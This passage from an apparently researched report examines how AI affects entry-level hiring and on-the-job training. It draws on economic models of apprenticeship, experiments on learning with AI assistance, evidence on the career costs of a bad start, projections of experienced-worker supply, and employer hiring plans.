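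The danger grows as AI approaches a trained person's ability. At a ratio of 1.1, the return has fallen by more than 70%, and a firm that spends 100 on recruiting and setting up each apprentice would lose money. Garicano also warns in his slides that collapse is more likely where taking on a new person is expensive. If anything, the table overstates the return, because it includes all of an apprentice's work once she is better than AI. A firm that could have AI do the basic work would count only what she adds beyond that.

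Martinez illustrates the two effects with a law firm. Junior lawyers start on more advanced work, which the firm can bill at a higher rate. But they also finish their training sooner, so the partners get fewer years of cheap work from them. AI also gives the juniors more to learn and makes the best-trained ones more productive. Rayo calls these effects "a race between the two".

The model doesn't establish whether the ratio is currently above e. To calculate it, a firm would have to know what AI produces without human help and what its trained staff produce with AI, and no such figures exist for whole occupations. The ratio could also change quickly. AI models have become much better at completing work alone, so it has fallen unless the output of trained people has risen just as fast. Even if the ratio is above e, firms may train fewer people than before. Each apprenticeship would be as profitable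 as before, but the number of apprentices also depends on how much work there is for them.

### What Ide adds about the next generation

In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, so today's novices will train the next ones. Each expert runs one project and hires novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they work for. Like Garicano and Rayo, Ide assumes that novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. They can pay for a good mentor by accepting a low wage, but the wage can't go below zero.

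The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one successor, so their methods spread. When machines can do more of the routine tasks, experts immediately get more done, and every project needs fewer novices. The best experts then take on fewer novices, and those they turn away learn from weaker experts. Those novices become weaker mentors themselves, and growth slows permanently.

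In the June 2026 revision of the model, every novice still has a job after automation, and all the damage comes from changes in who trains whom. If that is right, the number of entry-level jobs could stay level while training gets worse. A graduate who would have started at a leading bank might instead start at a small firm with less to teach her. Payroll data would still show her as a successful young hire.

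Growth in each period depends on the number of novices per expert, raised to a power that reflects how much better the best experts are than the rest. Ide draws the model's graphs with a power of 0.5 and an average of 1.7 novices per expert before automation and 1.2 after it. Growth falls from about 30% per period (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30) to about 10% (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10). Output jumps by 68% at first. Compared with what it would have been without automation, it is 19% higher two periods later, about level after three, and 16% lower after four. Ide chose the inputs to make the pattern visible, not to match a real economy.

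An earlier version of the paper, dated August 2025, did include a rough estimate for the United States. It assumed that people spend 20 years learning and 20 as experts, and that about two thirds of economic growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. It used this formula:

loss of annual growth = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth of 2% a year, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from tacit knowledge (0.65), θ is the spread of skill among experts (0.5), and T is 20 years. If AI took over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. At 30%, it would fall by about 0.35 points, and output would be about 20% lower after a century, despite an early gain of around 7%.

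These figures should carry little weight. Ide wrote that they were neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and left them out of the main text of the 2026 revision. The calculation assumes that AI only ever replaces junior work, that no new junior roles appear and that AI doesn't speed up innovation. It also assumes that for the next hundred years growth will depend on human experts as much as it does now, which looks doubtful given how fast AI is improving.

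The general argument is more useful, but Ide describes exceptions to it. If AI saves experts time, they may be able to run more projects. Suppose an expert runs one project with three novices, and with AI each project needs only two. If she can now run two projects, she trains four people instead of three, and automation speeds up learning. Technology that creates new tasks for juniors has the same effect. Automating routine tasks that teach nothing, such as renaming files, does no harm to learning.

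Ide thinks that experts have so far replaced juniors more than they have expanded, and cites the payroll and LinkedIn studies as evidence. Those studies don't follow the people who missed out on junior jobs, so they can't show whether they ended up with worse mentors. Ide acknowledges this and relies on anecdotal press reports that graduates are turning to smaller, less prestigious firms.

Even in the model, automation that slows growth leaves society worse off overall only if people give enough weight to the future compared with the immediate gains. The loss is possible because novices can't pay the best experts the full value of the training they receive. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores some of what the novice would have earned later.

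### Lower pay, better contracts and cheaper training

All these results depend on beginners being unable to pay for training in some other way. In the numerical example, the firm would hire the beginner again if she accepted 14 less in pay. She would still gain, because training will raise her later pay by 20. If such deals were easy, AI would lower the pay of first jobs but not remove the ones worth keeping.

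There is little sign of this in American payroll records, where starting pay for young recruits had no clear link with AI exposure. One reason is that minimum wages limit how far pay can fall. Graduates also have to pay rent, and banks have little reason to lend against their skills, which a bank can't seize if they fail to repay. Very low starting pay would also favour beginners whose parents can support them.

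In some jobs, beginners already work long hours in return for training. Ide notes that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, which makes their hourly pay much lower than it looks. But once AI can do the work that fills those hours, they are worth less to the firm and do less to make up for the expense of training.

A contract could help by keeping a trained worker from leaving, but not enough in the example, where the firm would gain 20 and lose 30 even if she were certain to stay. The contract would also have to make her give up part of her later pay rise, perhaps by working for less than the market rate for some years, which is one of the solutions Martinez describes. Such contracts are hard to write for tacit knowledge, because if she complains after two years that nobody taught her any judgement, a court has no good way to check. The contract could also tie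 her to a bad employer.

Still, contracts are fixed in Ide's model, and firms and workers have more reason to invent better ones as the old ones become less profitable. The models therefore probably overstate the long-run problem, though not necessarily the problem for people looking for a first job now.

Governments can pay some of the cost instead. Silicon Continent cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training. A payment of 14 would be enough in the numerical example. In practice, a government can't see which firms are close to hiring, so it would also pay many that would have trained people anyway.

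Rayo would rather have universities prepare students to be worth more than AI from their first day at work. In the example, a graduate would have to produce 44 instead of 30. This aim is sensible but difficult, because universities mostly teach codified knowledge, the kind AI is best at. Rayo suggests teaching broad principles that would help graduates direct AI and judge its output.

AI might also make training cheaper. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that it gives people basic competence quickly and narrows the gap between novices and veterans, so that a recruit could match an experienced professional after three months. If AI answered most of a beginner's questions, supervisors would spend less time on her. The firm would break even on hiring her if her cost fell from 60 to 46. This depends on her learning from the AI and not just using it to finish her work.

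But if a new recruit can quickly do what a veteran does, experience is worth less, and so is the training that provides it. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the beginner to 46 but also halves the later benefit of training, from 40 to 20. The firm then loses 16 while it trains her and expects to gain only 8 afterward, so it still doesn't hire her. She still misses out on a first job, but her training would have produced an overall gain of only 4, instead of 10, because the skills she would have learned are worth less.

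## Whether beginners still learn when AI does routine work

Beginners who get a first job may still miss out on training, because AI may do the tasks they would have learned from. In experiments, people who had AI do a task for them mostly learned less than people who worked without it. Those who asked it to explain things usually learned about as much, and sometimes more. But the experiments were short, and nobody has measured how skilled people become after several years of learning a job with AI.

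### Which routine tasks teach

LSI's *AI and the crisis of entry-level jobs* (2025) lists tasks that used to fill first jobs, including first drafts, reconciliations, call scripts and quality checks. The tasks were tedious, but newcomers learned from them which exceptions mattered and could make small mistakes safely.

A beginner learns from a task when it involves a problem she can't yet solve and she then finds out whether she got it right. She can learn a lot from a task at first and little from it later. For example, a law firm might ask a new lawyer to find the early termination clause in each of 200 leases. She learns a lot from the first 20, because landlords word the clause differently and a supervisor corrects her mistakes. Most of the other 180 are drudgery. If AI reviews all 200, she misses what she would have learned from the first 20, but she keeps most of that learning if she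 reviews 20 by hand and then compares her answers with the AI's.

Customer service also mixes routine work with work that teaches beginners. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents for a company that sells business software. Half of the agents' conversations were about payroll, taxes or account access, which include tasks even a novice probably knows, such as resetting a password. Agents learn more from rarer requests, such as deducting child support from an employee's wages. But AI helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those conversations by about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common ones. There were enough examples of the moderately rare problems for AI to be useful, while each agent had seen few.

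### An experiment with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Half the programmers could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

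The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

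The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the AI group had less practice at it. The median programmer ran into one error with AI and three without. Some errors were typos, which teach nothing. Others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several tasks at once, and programmers without AI had to learn how this works to fix them. Typing out code didn't help people learn either, since those who retyped the AI's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

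Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
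| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Programmers who ask good questions might have scored well anyway.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about first jobs than its title suggests. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning a new tool, which programmers do throughout their careers. The researchers also paid them a flat fee and told them to work fast, so they had less reason to learn than an employee who will need the library next week. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from newer AI systems, which can do whole tasks unaided and leave a beginner with less to think about.

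In the study's first trial run, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. A manager who wants juniors to practise without AI may find that rule just as hard to enforce.

### Answers and hints

Larger experiments support the idea that asking for answers is the problem, though they are further from office work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems and let some use GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In their second, better-designed experiment, with a final sample of 585, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the rest. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

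The session took about 15 minutes, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers or skipped problems. The result may therefore reflect people giving up more than losing skill. Participants also chose between hints and answers, as the programmers had.

A 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics gives better evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which kind of help students got. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice and worse afterwards than students without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version built to guide students largely avoided the harm. At work, though, it is usually easiest to ask for the answer, and asking takes almost no effort. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often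 when each request cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

### How surgical trainees lost practice to robots

Beginners lost practice to new technology before generative AI existed. Matt Beane, a management researcher, watched 94 operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more, as he describes in IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). In traditional surgery, trainees learned well by gradually doing more of the operation, according to Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018). With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments without a trainee's help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

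A few surgical trainees learned anyway. Some specialised in robotics early and neglected everything else, or used their spare time to practise on simulators and watch YouTube videos. Others performed procedures they could barely manage, with little supervision, which hospitals would not want to make a policy.

Office juniors could lose training in the same way if experienced staff use AI to finish jobs they would once have handed down. The University of Bath article on learning at work warns that experienced staff may stop delegating altogether. The comparison isn't exact, because surgeons with robots still needed the skills their trainees were failing to learn, whereas AI may make some of the skills juniors used to need unnecessary. But the surgical trainees, like the novices in Ide's model, had jobs and still got worse training.

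### When AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

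With AI doing some of the writing, the students spent more of their time reading and searching for information. Those who used it to explain ideas kept their higher test scores, while those who had it draft text wrote somewhat better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later.

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota expected AI to weaken students' understanding and found that it did not, according to the abstract reproduced in *To AI or not to AI…* (2026). About 100 law students wrote a memo summarising an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, and half of them could use AI. The AI users did no worse on a closed-book quiz about the rule. Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's case, and the students who had used AI on the first memo did better.

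Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* probably goes too far in saying that early use of AI appeared to strengthen the students' independent reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. AI had made the first memos 50% to 70% better, so the AI users may simply have had better notes. The quiz is a better test of what they had learned, and its results are reassuring enough.

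The evidence from real jobs comes from the customer support study. Its AI tool read conversations as they happened and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced ones resolved 30% more. Agents with AI performed as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six months.

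Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied outages of an AI tool to find out whether customer-support agents had learned from it or just relied on it. During outages, agents still finished conversations 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool. The improvement was small if the tool failed a month after they got it and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely improved.

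This is encouraging, but the effect is suspiciously large. Conversations shortened by more during breakdowns than the 10% to 15% measured when the tool was working, and agents should not be faster without help than with it. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the conversations during them may have been easier. The economists could also see how long a conversation took during a breakdown, but not whether the agent had solved the customer's problem.

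Support agents who followed AI most closely learned the most, while programmers who did so learned little. One likely reason is that an agent sees how the customer responds to each suggestion and can reuse the wording that works, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code sees only that it works. The agents' training before AI was also poor, consisting of brief weekly coaching in which managers often just told them to be quicker.

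### Finishing a task and knowing how to do it

Most of these results are compatible because some measure performance and others measure skill. Performance is what someone produces with the tools available. Skill includes being able to do the work unaided, tell whether it is right and recover when it goes wrong. AI can improve performance immediately, whether it increases skill, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

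| Study | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Not significantly faster | Lower quiz scores |
| Liu and colleagues | More fraction problems solved | Fewer solved |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays little better | Higher test scores |
| Minnesota law professors | Much better memos | Quiz scores no lower, better second memo |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | More issues resolved per hour | Shorter conversations |

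How well people did with AI is a poor guide to how well they did afterwards. It seems to matter more whether AI took over the practice they needed. Students learning about carbon capture could let AI do some of the writing and still learn the subject. Programmers who let it deal with errors missed practice in what the quiz tested. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

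A beginner who works faster also sees more cases, which can make up for learning less from each. If an agent resolves 30% more issues an hour and learns 20% less from each, she still learns 4% more per hour (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If she learns 40% less from each, she learns 22% less per hour (1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78). Both groups in the programming and fraction experiments were given the same tasks, so those experiments could not measure any benefit from doing more of them.

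Performance figures can also improve when the work itself has not. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in an experiment at Alibaba, AI made support agents faster and raised their customer ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to come back. The best agents' service got worse. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings might conclude that the weaker agents had become more skilled, but the experiment did not test their skill.

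### Juniors who check AI's work

Some employers want beginners to skip routine work and supervise the AI that does it. Kathryn Diaz, head of personnel at Cognizant, expects new hires to make judgement calls early, for example by reviewing AI's output and passing complex cases to experts (Diaz, in *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work*). Cognizant hired 25,000 new graduates in 2025, so it has some experience training beginners, but it also has an interest in telling clients that this approach works.

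People can judge some kinds of work without having done it. Anyone can see whether a set of accounts balances, or look up whether a court case that AI cites exists. It is much harder to notice a missing clause in a contract, or code that works for ten users but will fail for ten thousand. The reviewer has to know what should be there, and people often learn that by leaving it out themselves and having someone point it out.

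Research on programming mostly suggests that beginners have trouble catching AI's mistakes. Earlier studies reviewed in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that people without training may assume code is correct because it runs. Students in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) submitted AI-written code that appeared to work and found the errors only when they ran it later. In medicine, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that inexperienced readers of mammograms are the most easily misled by a wrong suggestion from AI. Juniors reading breast ultrasound scans also gain the most from AI's help, so inexperienced readers may do better on average with AI and still be the least able to catch its mistakes.

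Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they used AI mainly where they could check the result, and were cautious because mistakes have worse consequences for newcomers. Their caution is sensible, but it doesn't help them catch errors they don't know to look for. Shen and Tamkin's result is also a problem for the plan to have beginners supervise AI, because the skill that AI use weakened most was finding errors, which supervisors need.

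Senior staff do much of the checking. Those interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) described catching AI's mistakes in juniors' code and using their review comments to teach. One warned that AI produces so much code that reviewers get exhausted and let mistakes through. If that happens, juniors lose feedback as well as practice.

Better AI would make checking less necessary but also harder to learn. Suppose a junior reviews 50 pieces of work a day. If AI gets 10% of them wrong, she has five errors a day to learn from. At 1%, she has one every two days, and if she misses it she may never find out. An employer could plant known errors in the work she reviews and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. It could also have her do some tasks herself before she sees the AI's version, as with the first 20 leases.

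### Skill after several years

The experiments followed people for between 15 minutes and a week, and the customer support study covered months. The best-known field evidence on longer use comes from experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

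*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics have pointed out that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not clearly fall. Only 19 doctors took part. Even if their skills did decline, losing a skill is different from never acquiring it, because an experienced doctor may recover it with some practice, while a beginner would have to learn it for the first time.

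A proper test would randomly assign some new recruits to use AI freely and others to do part of their work by hand for two or three years. Researchers would then test how well both groups work without AI and how well they find errors in its output. Few employers would want to limit AI use for half of their recruits for that long, and the tools would have changed by the end. The support agents used a tool built on GPT-3, and the programmers used GPT-4o, both now far behind the best models.

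Working without AI may also be the wrong test for people who will nearly always have it. Employers care about how much these people add to what AI produces alone. Someone who learned with AI could do badly on an unaided test and still add as much as someone who learned without it, or could add nothing. No study has compared the two groups after several years in a job.

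## Effects on careers and the future supply of experienced workers

A fall in entry-level hiring can hurt the people who don't get hired and, some years later, leave employers short of experienced staff. If AI ends up doing experienced workers' jobs too, employers will have no shortage, but the people who missed out on a first job will still have lost years of pay.

Studies of past recessions suggest that a bad start to a career lowers earnings for ten years or more. A future shortage of experienced workers is harder to predict. The possible drop in supply is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how many experienced workers employers will want in the 2030s.

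### What a bad start costs

Anyone who missed out on a first job because of AI did so in the past four years, so it is too early to measure the effect on a whole career. Economists have much better evidence on people who started work in a recession.

*Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2018) compared Americans who entered the labour market between 1976 and 2015 in states and years with different unemployment rates. A rise of three percentage points in unemployment, roughly what a typical recession brings, lowered new entrants' earnings by about 11% at first. The loss shrank slowly and was still 2.6% after ten years. The total loss was about 60% of one year's average earnings, or $30,000 for a group averaging $50,000 a year. Entrants lost earnings at first because they worked less and were paid less, and later mainly because they were paid less.

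Some young people might have escaped a bad job market by moving to another state or staying in education, which would distort the comparison. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using where and when people were born, which a recession can't change, and got similar results. Their figures are probably a little low, because they leave out people who earned nothing all year.

The losses were largest for non-white workers and people who had not finished high school. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI require a degree, so studies of graduates are a better guide here. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates' losses lasted ten years. Schwandt and von Wachter put the initial loss in that study at about 6% for the same rise in unemployment. They also cite Kahn's 2010 study of Americans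 who graduated from college in the deep recession of the early 1980s, which found somewhat larger losses lasting up to 15 years. Von Wachter's review of this research, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (2020), concludes that the effects tend to fade after ten to fifteen years.

These figures are averages for everyone who started work at a bad time, including people who found a good job anyway. An average loss of 11% could mean that everybody earns 11% less, or that one person in five earns 55% less and the rest lose nothing. The American payroll records suggest that AI's effect would be closer to the second case, since employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but have hardly changed starting pay. The loss could therefore be small on average but very large for the people who missed out.

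### How AI may differ from a recession

Graduates who start work in a recession recover partly because the recession ends. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that the Canadian graduates started at lower-paying employers and gradually moved to better ones. The more advantaged moved up quickly, while some of the less advantaged never fully caught up. But graduates can only move up if better employers are hiring. If law firms permanently want fewer beginners, a graduate who takes a job in a shop in 2026 will still find few openings in 2029, and she will be competing with newer graduates for them.

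Limited work experience will also count against recent graduates. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 American executives and senior talent leaders in spring 2026 and asked them to rank profiles of recent graduates. They most wanted people with related work experience, such as an internship, and ranked a graduate with perfect grades and no work history last.

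AI leaves young workers more alternatives than a recession, which cuts hiring almost everywhere. In the American payroll data, young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI but grew in less exposed ones. Someone who can't get work as a programmer could train as a nurse. She would lose part of her degree's value and perhaps two or three years of pay, but might then have a normal career.

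A cut in hiring by some employers but not others would be a closer comparison than a recession. In research cited by Ide, Arellano-Bover found that when large firms happen to hire fewer people, young workers start elsewhere, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills. This suggests that a worker's first employer matters even when the wider economy is healthy.

A permanent fall in entry-level hiring would also be hard to detect with the methods of the recession studies, which compare people who graduated in bad years with people who graduated in better ones. If every cohort after 2022 does equally badly, the 2025 graduates will look no worse than the 2028 graduates, although both are worse off than people who started in 2019. Something similar may have happened around the Great Recession of 2008. The economics website EconoFact reports that people who graduated around that time lost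 more than the severity of the downturn would predict, and that employment had not recovered for later cohorts. That was years before ChatGPT, so a poor decade for graduates would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

### A smaller cohort ten years on

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, argues that a firm that cuts junior hiring for several years will later have fewer people with mature judgement and knowledge of how the firm works.

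Suppose employers in an occupation normally hire 1,000 beginners a year, and 60% of them are still in the occupation ten years later. Now suppose hiring falls by 20%, to 800 a year, for five years. If the same proportion stay, each of those five cohorts will have 480 people left after ten years instead of 600, for a total of 2,400 instead of 3,000.

The table shows how this changes if more or fewer people stay, or if experienced people join from other occupations or countries.

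| What happens | Experienced people at this level | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring stays at 1,000 a year | 3,000 | |
| Hiring falls to 800 a year, 60% stay | 2,400 | −20% |
| Hiring falls, 66% stay | 2,640 | −12% |
| Hiring falls, 75% stay | 3,000 | 0 |
| Hiring falls, 50% stay | 2,000 | −33% |
| Hiring falls, 60% stay, 300 join from elsewhere | 2,700 | −10% |

Better retention could close the whole gap, but the share of workers who leave within ten years would have to drop from 40% to 25%. Higher pay for scarce staff would persuade some to stay. Employers may also reject the applicants who were least likely to stay. If only 30% of the 200 people rejected each year would have stayed ten years, the occupation loses 300 experienced people instead of 600.

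Juniors who spend their days checking AI's output and learn little from it might also leave sooner, which would make the future shortage of experienced workers larger than the original cut in hiring.

Hiring experienced workers from a competitor eases one firm's shortage but does not increase the number in the occupation. That number grows when people return to the occupation or move into it from related work. For now, employers do not seem to be short of experienced workers, judging by Indeed's figures on how many of them apply for entry-level jobs.

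Hiring more beginners later helps only slowly. If employers go back to hiring 1,000 a year, the gap stops growing but never closes. Suppose instead that they make up for the cut by hiring 1,200 a year for the next five years. When the small cohorts have 10 to 14 years' experience, they are still 600 people short, and the extra recruits need another five years to reach that level.

Ide mentions a related model by Friebel and colleagues (2026), in which AI changes how many juniors firms want for each senior. Firms in the model freeze hiring, and their staffing then fluctuates before it settles. Graduates a few years apart could therefore face very different job prospects.

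The fall is much smaller as a share of the whole experienced workforce. If careers last 40 years and nobody leaves between the tenth year and retirement, the occupation normally has 30 cohorts with at least ten years' experience, or 18,000 people. Losing 600 of them is a fall of 3.3%. Employers could mostly cope by giving a 45-year-old some work they would once have given a 33-year-old, although they would pay more for it. A ten-year cut would remove 6.7%, and only a 30-year cut would remove the full 20%.

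A five-year dip in hiring is more likely to cause a shortage of mid-level staff than a general shortage of expertise. The length of the dip matters more than its depth in any one year, and payroll records can't show in advance how long it will last.

A shortage of experienced workers could begin to show in 2027 or 2028. Many employers count someone as experienced after four or five years, and people who would normally have started in 2023 would reach that point then. If there are too few of them, pay at that level should rise faster than pay for both beginners and veterans.

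### Whether AI will do experienced workers' tasks

The forecast of a shortage depends on employers still wanting about as many experienced workers as they do today. AI may be doing much of those workers' jobs by the time people now missing out on entry-level jobs would have gained enough experience to do them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR update, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

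At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. It would pass 2,000 hours, a full working year, before the end of 2028. People who should have started work in 2023 would not have ten years' experience until 2033. The trend may not continue that long, but a forecast of a shortage in 2033 is hard to take seriously if it ignores the trend.

However, a time horizon is better evidence about juniors than about experienced staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it compares AI with someone who doesn't know the project, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. An experienced employee who knows the software, the client and what went wrong last time may do the same work much faster. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. In METR's original study,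 AI did worse on messier tasks, which are common in most jobs.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is very large. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections based on METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

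A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which AI would cover in 18 months at METR's rate. The gap would therefore only delay AI's arrival in experienced work, unless performance on real work improves more slowly than that. Naam argues that it does, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months is too short to settle the question.

AI is also weaker at judgement, which is much of what employers pay experienced people for. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But models have improved a lot at this work in one year. METR rated earlier models "clearly below the bar" and rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5,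 "borderline above".

A similar pattern appears in how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI models that carry out programming work on their own. Between January and August 2026, the researchers gave these agents longer and more complex tasks but rarely used them for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Fewer tasks or fewer people

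The number of experienced people employers will want depends on how much work customers buy as well as on what AI can do. In the cohort example, employers normally have 3,000 people at the middle level, and the fall in hiring leaves them with 2,400. If AI lets each of them do 25% more and the amount of work stays the same, 2,400 people are exactly enough. But if the work also becomes cheaper and customers buy 25% more of it, employers need 3,000 people again.

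Employers may also want a person to take responsibility for the work. A client who loses money on bad advice wants someone to answer for it, and some professions require a licensed person to approve work. These jobs could survive long after AI can do most of their tasks, though one person might then approve the work of many AI agents.

Demand for experienced workers has held up so far. Senior job postings on Indeed rose in the year to May 2026 while entry-level postings fell, even though AI models could by then do many tasks that take a skilled person hours. *The Capability Transfer* offers a possible reason. In its model, AI lets anyone do codified work to a fair standard but helps less with tacit work, where good results also require skills that only senior staff have. If AI gets better at tacit work, the protection this gives senior staff will weaken.

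A shortage of experienced workers is most plausible in the next five years or so, among people with roughly four to ten years' experience, and in work that depends on knowing a particular client or system. Predictions for the late 2030s depend mostly on guesses about AI, and counting today's graduates does little to improve them.

The outcome also matters to the people who missed a first job. If a shortage develops, employers will have a reason to hire late starters, and some of these people may enter the occupation at 28 instead of 22. If AI does the experienced work instead, they are unlikely to get that second chance. They would be less far behind the people who did get in, but only because experience would be worth less.

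### Employers that plan to hire more beginners

Some employers are hiring more junior workers because they expect a shortage of experienced ones. In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier that "AI can do most of them", according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). She concluded that IBM had to rewrite the jobs.

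Junior software developers at IBM now spend less time coding and more time with clients, while junior human resources staff step in when a chatbot can't help, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*. The article adds that company leaders see hiring young people now as a way to avoid a shortage of mid-level staff later. LaMoreaux told a conference that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring" (Fortune, 2026).

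This makes commercial sense if other firms cut back. IBM can choose from more applicants now, and will have its own mid-level staff when competitors have to bid for theirs. The usual risk is that those competitors hire away the people IBM has trained. IBM will also have overspent if AI can do mid-level work by 2030. But because the period is only three to five years, the bet doesn't depend on what AI will do in the late 2030s.

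The plan is not yet evidence that beginners are getting more jobs. IBM declined to give hiring figures when it announced the increase (Constantz, *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*). Tripling could mean going from 200 recruits to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000, and it could follow a year of unusually low hiring. To judge the plan, outsiders would need to know how many beginners started work in 2025 and in 2026, and how many stayed. IBM also sells AI to other companies, which will buy it more willingly if they think it creates jobs for young people. Cognizant's 25,000 new graduates in 2025 are better evidence in one respect, because the company had already hired them.

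### What employers say in surveys

The Strada survey suggests that many employers besides IBM are increasing entry-level hiring. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% reported an increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported a decrease, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Talent leaders who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 outnumbered those who expected it to reduce hiring by 2.7 to 1. Among firms that named a factor significantly increasing their entry-level hiring, 27% said greater use of AI was the most important one.

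This seems to contradict the payroll data, possibly because Strada's survey, like the one of Indian IT firms, counts firms rather than workers, so many small increases can outnumber a few very large cuts. It also covers every industry, including hospitality and construction, where AI does little of the work. A hotel group that has tried a chatbot and is opening new hotels would count as an AI user that is hiring more beginners.

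The 2025 figures cover hiring that had already happened, although they rely on executives' own accounts. The 2026 figures are expectations, and employers' forecasts about AI and jobs have a poor record, as the New York Fed's surveys showed. There is no obvious reason to trust optimistic forecasts more than pessimistic ones.

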